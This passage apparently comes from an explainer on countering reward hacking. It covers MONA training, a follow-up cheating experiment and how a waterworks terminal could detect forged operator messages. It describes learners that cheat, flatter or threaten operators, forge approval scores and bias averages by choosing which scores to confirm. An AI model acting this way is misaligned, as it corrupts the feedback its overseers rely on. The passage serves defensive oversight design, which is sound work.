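MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance, so a MONA learner would have had difficulty learning it. If approval perfectly reflected the long-term value of each action, MONA wouldn't reduce performance. If approval reflects how well a particular expert would do from each position, the learner will do at least as well as the expert. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems that existed then, since people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They also warned that a learner may take the first step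 of a hack because it happens to look good, and that MONA can't prevent flattery, which takes only one step.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with imperfect approval. In data the original researchers released for the camera game, an ordinary learner cheated in 91.5% of games, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with estimates from two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The best of these learners didn't cheat either, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time.

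Heath gave these learners at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. A learner that can hardly play the game has few chances to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence. With longer training, the learners might play well or they might cheat.

### Proving who typed it

None of these designs prevents the learner from influencing an honest operator, and they don't stop strangers or faulty programs from adding their own messages. A real terminal would therefore need some way to check where messages come from, such as a card the operator must insert or a keyboard the learner can't reach. This would stop the learner from passing off its own text as the operator's, but it wouldn't stop an operator from typing a 10 because of flattery or a threat.

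Stricter checks also refuse more genuine messages. Suppose the terminal receives 1,000 messages a month, 980 from the operator and 20 forged. A program scores each message by how suspicious it looks. The scores of genuine messages follow a bell curve, and those of forged messages follow the same curve moved up by three standard deviations.

| The check refuses messages that score | Forged messages accepted | Genuine messages refused |
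|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations above the genuine average | 10 | 1 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 3 | 22 |
| 1 standard deviation above | fewer than 1 | 155 |

The strictest setting stops about three more forgeries than the middle one but refuses 133 more genuine messages. It refuses the genuine messages that look least like the operator's usual ones, so these probably include most of those in which the operator changes their mind.

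At the middle setting, the check catches 39 messages, of which 22 are genuine. Deleting all 39 loses those 22 and destroys the evidence that the check is making mistakes.

Discounting suspicious scores keeps some of the information. If 57% of them are genuine, the learner can give each a weight of 0.57 when it averages them. However, this leaves some motive to forge, because two forged 10s at half weight raise the total as much as one at full weight. Designers would need to limit the combined weight of all doubtful messages. Discounting also makes no sense for an order such as "stop", which the learner either obeys or doesn't.

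The waterworks could set the messages aside for someone to review. At two minutes each, reviewing 39 messages a month would take 78 minutes, while the strictest setting would catch 175 and take nearly six hours. Review recovers most of the genuine messages and shows how often the check is wrong, as long as the learner can't influence the reviewer or edit the queue. But a "stop" message is useless if it waits days for review, so the learner should halt first and let the reviewer decide whether to restart it.

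Asking the operator again is quicker, and the operator is usually the best person to ask. But a learner that chooses when to ask can bias the average. Suppose half of the operator's scores are 3s and half are 9s, averaging 6. The learner asks the operator to confirm every 3 and none of the 9s. A quarter of the time the operator is too busy to reply, and the unconfirmed 3 is discarded. The average rises to 6.4, although every remaining score is honest. To prevent this, a separate program could choose which scores need confirming, include some at random, and write the question. If the operator doesn't reply, the original score should stand unless there is other evidence against it.

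The right setting for the check depends on how many messages the learner forges, and so on how strong its motive to forge them is. If a better training method reduced forged messages from 20 a month to 2, the middle setting would refuse 22 genuine messages and about 2 forged ones, so more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. The waterworks could then move to the most lenient setting, which would let through about one forgery a month and refuse about one genuine message.
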